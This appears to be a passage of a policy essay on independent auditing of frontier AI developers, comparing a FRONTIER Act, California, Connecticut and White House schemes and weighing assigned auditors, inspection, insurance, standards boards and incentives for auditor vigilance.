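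Having a separate body inspect auditors addresses the leniency of peer review. Before-and-after evidence on PCAOB inspection is fairly strong, but it shows that investors trusted companies' accounts more, not necessarily that audits improved.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the office that grants an IVO's licence would also judge its later work, so revoking the licence would mean admitting a mistake. A separate inspector would not have to do that, but would require a second group of scarce experts. A small unit that shared laboratories with the licensing office but reported to someone else might be enough.

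### Consulting and job moves

Andersen advised Enron on deals that Andersen's auditors then had to judge. A ban on such consulting costs the auditor some income, but the client can buy its advice elsewhere. The case for the ban rests mostly on examples like Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act both restricted consulting and created the PCAOB, so researchers cannot easily separate the two effects.

The evidence for limits on job moves also comes mostly from individual careers, such as Ali Bahrami's at the FAA, and the limits keep experts out of jobs in a field that has few of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes cooling-off periods for people moving from a developer to an auditor or back. California requires a wait only for people moving from a developer to an auditor. A common fund could pay people while they wait, which would make the limits easier to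 accept, but experts would still be scarce.

### Publishing the findings

Publication is supposed to let outsiders notice a weak audit or an agency that ignores a bad one. In accounting, however, audit firms did not gain or lose clients according to what PCAOB inspectors wrote about them. This may be because the inspection reports give no overall verdict, or because clients did not want a stricter auditor. An AI developer's insurers and business customers might take more notice.

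Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer decides what to redact from the published report. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide and may read the full report. Researchers and journalists cannot demand a review, and the bill exempts the reports from freedom of information requests.

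Anthropic has proposed a useful addition, quoted in the Assembly committee's July analysis of SB 813. An independent evaluator would read the developer's full risk report and publish a review of it, including whether the redactions were appropriate and hid anything important. The evaluator could also publish concerns about the company's conduct. The arrangement would cost little and reveal no dangerous details, but it depends on the evaluator being willing to embarrass the company that hired it.

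### Penalties short of revocation

An agency might never revoke the licence of an auditor it cannot replace, but it can more easily use fines, bans on individual partners or limits on new clients. In the earlier example, an honest report cost the auditor $5 million on average. If inspectors caught half of all false passes and always imposed a $10 million fine, a false pass would cost the auditor just as much in fines, on average.

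The case for graded penalties rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. The FAA withdrew Boeing's certification powers and later returned some of them, which shows that an agency will use a limited sanction against a company it can't close, but doesn't prove that the sanction improved safety. A large firm may treat fines as a business expense, and officials can use a series of small penalties to harass an auditor without attracting much attention.

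The FRONTIER Act's daily fines apply only to developers. The department could perhaps write rules for suspensions, but fines on auditors would probably need another vote in Congress, because federal agencies generally cannot create financial penalties without authority from a statute.

### Reasons and appeals

Political misuse is harder to hide when an agency must give reasons for its decisions, and an appeal lets someone outside the agency test those reasons. The evidence is a handful of court cases, and the two opposite rulings on Anthropic show that the protection an appeal gives can depend on the court.

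The FRONTIER Act describes hearings and court review for emergency orders, but not for decisions about an auditor's licence. General federal law would fill part of the gap. An agency usually has to warn a licence holder and give it a chance to comply before starting revocation proceedings, and courts can review the final decision. But the agency can skip the warning when public health or safety requires it, and almost any decision about an AI auditor could fall under that exception.

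Appeals can keep a bad auditor in business for months. One compromise would be to let an auditor finish its current work during an appeal, unless the agency had evidence of fraud, but not take new clients.

### Where the safeguards conflict

More auditors would ease a shortage, make each one easier to replace and bring more methods into use. But in Chile, new competitors made car inspections more lenient, and manufacturers in Europe had 78 device certifiers to try. A government that lets companies choose their auditors therefore has to weigh the added capacity against the risk that companies will shop for lenient ones. Having the government assign auditors largely removes this conflict, because a company gains nothing from a lenient auditor it cannot select. This seems to me the strongest reason to include assignment among the safeguards.

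An agency needs enough power to control auditors, but an official can misuse that power. Dividing the power among several bodies makes misuse harder. One office could license auditors, a lottery could assign them to developers, and a separate inspector could recommend penalties. An official who wanted to hurt a developer would then need help from people in other offices. The division would also slow honest regulators down, so urgent cases need a faster route with an early hearing.

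Secrecy is a harder problem. Publishing how an auditor defeated a model's safeguards could help attackers, but withholding the whole report could protect a careless auditor. An agency can publish the verdict, the scope of the audit and any limits on access while keeping the dangerous methods confidential. More than one public body should still see the full text, even though each extra reader raises the risk of a leak. The present administration has favoured more secrecy. MLex (2026) reports criticism of its decision not to publish the details of a voluntary assessment scheme promised in a June executive order.

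### The safeguards in four AI schemes

Connecticut first set out its pilot programme for IVOs in SB 5, then replaced that text through *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly (2026)). The legislature's analysts call the new provisions "substantially similar" (Connecticut General Assembly (2026)). The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs.

According to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of SB 5 (2026), a company can use its verification as evidence in some private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but only for the risks that the IVO checked. The verification does not help the company in cases brought by the state's Attorney General. The company also loses the right to use it if it behaved recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. The FRONTIER Act does not itself require companies to fix what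 the auditor finds, but this rule gives them an unusual incentive to do so.

The table treats California's two laws together. "Left to later rules" means that the text is silent on a point that regulators could settle.

| Safeguard | FRONTIER Act | California | Connecticut | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | No; the developer retains its IVO | No; hiring an IVO is voluntary | No; the company chooses | No; the company chooses |
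| Common fund | Left to later rules | No; the client may pay a market fee | No; the company pays | No commitment |
| Back-checks | Allowed but not required | Left to later rules | Left to later rules | No commitment |
| Separate inspector | No; yearly outside report on the IVO market | No; the agency may investigate complaints | No; IVOs report yearly to the Attorney General | No commitment |
| Limits on consulting and job moves | Left to later rules for IVOs | No auditing of one's own work; some limits on job moves | IVO must be an independent third party | No commitment |
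| Published findings | Redacted report within 30 days | No; the client receives the report | Participation must be transparent to the public | No commitment |
| Penalties short of revocation | Left to later rules | Suspension for IVOs | Suspension | No commitment |
| Reasons and appeals | Left to later rules for licences | Registered auditors can contest removal; IVO procedures due by 2028 | Listed grounds for removal; appeals left to later rules | No commitment |

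None of the four AI laws assigns auditors or requires back-checks. California has the clearest rules on personal conflicts of interest. But under AB 1405, as published by CalMatters, audit reports go to the client, so members of the public who suspect a bad audit may have little to report.

Connecticut's grounds for suspending or revoking an IVO's approval include a misleading verification process, harm that exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods, and a finding that the IVO's continued participation "would not be in the public interest". That last phrase could cover either an unforeseen danger or a dislike of one client. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028. Counting participants and complaints would reveal little about whether the audits were accurate, so the evaluators should repeat some of the audits.

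The FRONTIER Act has the strongest rules on access and reporting, but leaves much of the auditor's independence to regulations. Under the Accord, each company and its auditor settle even basic questions by agreement.

### The frontier auditing proposal

The fullest alternative is a proposal that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. Auditors would examine a developer's whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed.

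The proposal defines four levels of assurance for audits. Level 1 is the best current practice. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors rely less on what the company says and need more confidential information. Auditors at level 4 could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

Under the proposal, an accreditation programme would certify auditors at several tiers and in particular specialties. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would write standards subject to government approval and could withdraw accreditation. The proposal also calls for standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Its legal protection for auditors would depend on their following good practice and must not leave a gap in liability, but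 the FRONTIER Act's immunity would protect even a careless IVO.

The strongest objection is that audits at the levels available today could miss a determined fraud. PIP deceived its certifier with false records, and a developer might deceive a level 2 auditor in a similar way. The public might assume from an accredited auditor's name that the audit provides more protection than it does. Publishing the audit's level would help if readers understood that level 2 does not rule out deception.

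The proposal would also let organisations that already test models help decide who could compete with them, as North Carolina's dentists did. The "AI evaluation ecosystem" would set up the accreditation programme, and several contributors to the proposal work for such organisations, including METR and Apollo Research.

### Mandatory insurance

AI Frontiers would replace developer-paid IVOs with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that wrongly judged a developer safe could lose its own money, whereas a lenient auditor may lose only its reputation. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $1 billion and estimates a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that would use up the whole policy. A safety measure that halves this chance saves the insurer an average of $5 million a year, which gives the insurer good reason to require the measure or charge lower premiums to developers that adopt it.

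Insurers may even invest in safety where their clients would not. In LawAI's example of fire insurance, making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, so the owner gains only part of the benefit, while an insurer that covers most of the street gains much more of it. An insurer that covers several AI developers might similarly pay for research that helps all of them.

Insurers would first need to find out what their clients are doing. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers cannot see which models a client runs or whether its claimed controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such controls. This evidence mostly concerns companies that use AI, and a law could give a frontier developer's insurer better access. Someone would still have to do the audit,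 though insurance might change who hires the auditor.

The most serious objection is that an insurer with a $1 billion limit loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. A higher limit would help, but only up to the amount the insurer could pay. Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate the chance of such a disaster.

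Trout (2024) would have the government cover these losses. Developers of models above a certain computing threshold would have to join the scheme, and each would pay a fee based on its risk. The government could then reward safer conduct without an insurer in between. But officials would have to estimate the risk, and could overcharge a company they disliked. Trout also concedes that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe.

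### An independent standards board

Auditors need standards to measure a company against. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to set them, but legislators cut it from the bill. According to the Assembly committee, the commission's seven members would have come from a large AI business, a small one, academia, civil society, labour, the state's accountancy board and the Attorney General's office. Outside experts could have submitted advanced standards for approval, and the commission would have reviewed all its standards every year.

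This would have stopped each auditor from inventing its own test and given outsiders something specific to measure capture against. Businesses would have held two of the commission's seven seats, whereas dentists held a majority on North Carolina's dental board. The proposal also had political and industry backing for a while. MLex reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 813, although other parts of the industry wanted the commission removed.

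The best argument against the commission is that it might have locked in tests before anyone knew which ones worked. Its yearly reviews could have fallen behind models that change every few months, and auditors might have kept following an outdated standard because it protected them in court. A board could reduce this risk by setting the required outcomes and minimum evidence and letting auditors choose the tests. It would then again need back-checks to tell whether an unfamiliar test was good enough.

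The final law leaves it to the state agency to identify and consider existing standards. GovBuddy's text of SB 813 also requires the agency to avoid duplicate work where practical by accepting audits that meet similar requirements elsewhere. That would save money, but any weakness in the other scheme would then carry over to California's.

### Direct public inspection

The government could also do the most dangerous checks itself, as Stein and colleagues recommend based on their comparison of nine industries. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this, as it does for nuclear safety.

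The cost is manageable. If 200 people cost $400,000 each per year, including equipment and overheads, the total would be $80 million a year. Six developers could cover this with a levy of about $13 million each, or 0.4% of the minimum yearly spending in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Government pay rules and slow hiring are bigger obstacles than the cost.

Public inspectors would depend on politicians rather than on a client's next contract. The Commerce Department, which runs the government's AI testing centre, also sent the June order against Anthropic. An inspector who reports to the same officials may find it hard to contradict them. This dependence is a stronger objection to public inspection than cost, although licensed IVOs would face similar pressure through their licences. A public laboratory might be more independent than either if its leaders were protected from dismissal and it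 had to publish its results, but the Supreme Court has limited how far Congress can provide that protection.

### Rewarding auditors who stay vigilant

Trying to make auditors stricter by paying them for every danger they find can backfire. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, shows how, using a mathematical model of the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose. In the model, companies and private regulators gradually copy whichever strategies earn more. Companies may learn to behave safely only when their regulator is thorough.

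Paying auditors for each violation they find can give them a reason to become lazy, as a simplified example with invented figures shows. Suppose a thorough audit costs $4 million more than a lazy one. Developers behave well under a thorough auditor and cut corners under a lazy one, who notices 30% of the time. If the government pays $10 million per violation found, the thorough auditor finds nothing and loses $4 million, while the lazy auditor earns $3 million on average.

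Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the payment when the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught. In the example, the thorough auditor would keep $6 million after its extra costs. The lazy one would still average $3 million if the government discovered every miss.

The weakness is that the government has to discover what auditors miss. If it finds only a share d of the misses, the lazy auditor earns 10 − 7d million dollars on average, so thoroughness pays only when d is above about 57%. Thoroughness also loses its advantage if developers behave well whoever audits them, since a lazy auditor then misses nothing. The government could hide known flaws in some of the models it gives auditors to test, so that there is always something to find. Auditors who recognised the planted flaws could be thorough only on those models,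 so the tests would have to look like ordinary work.
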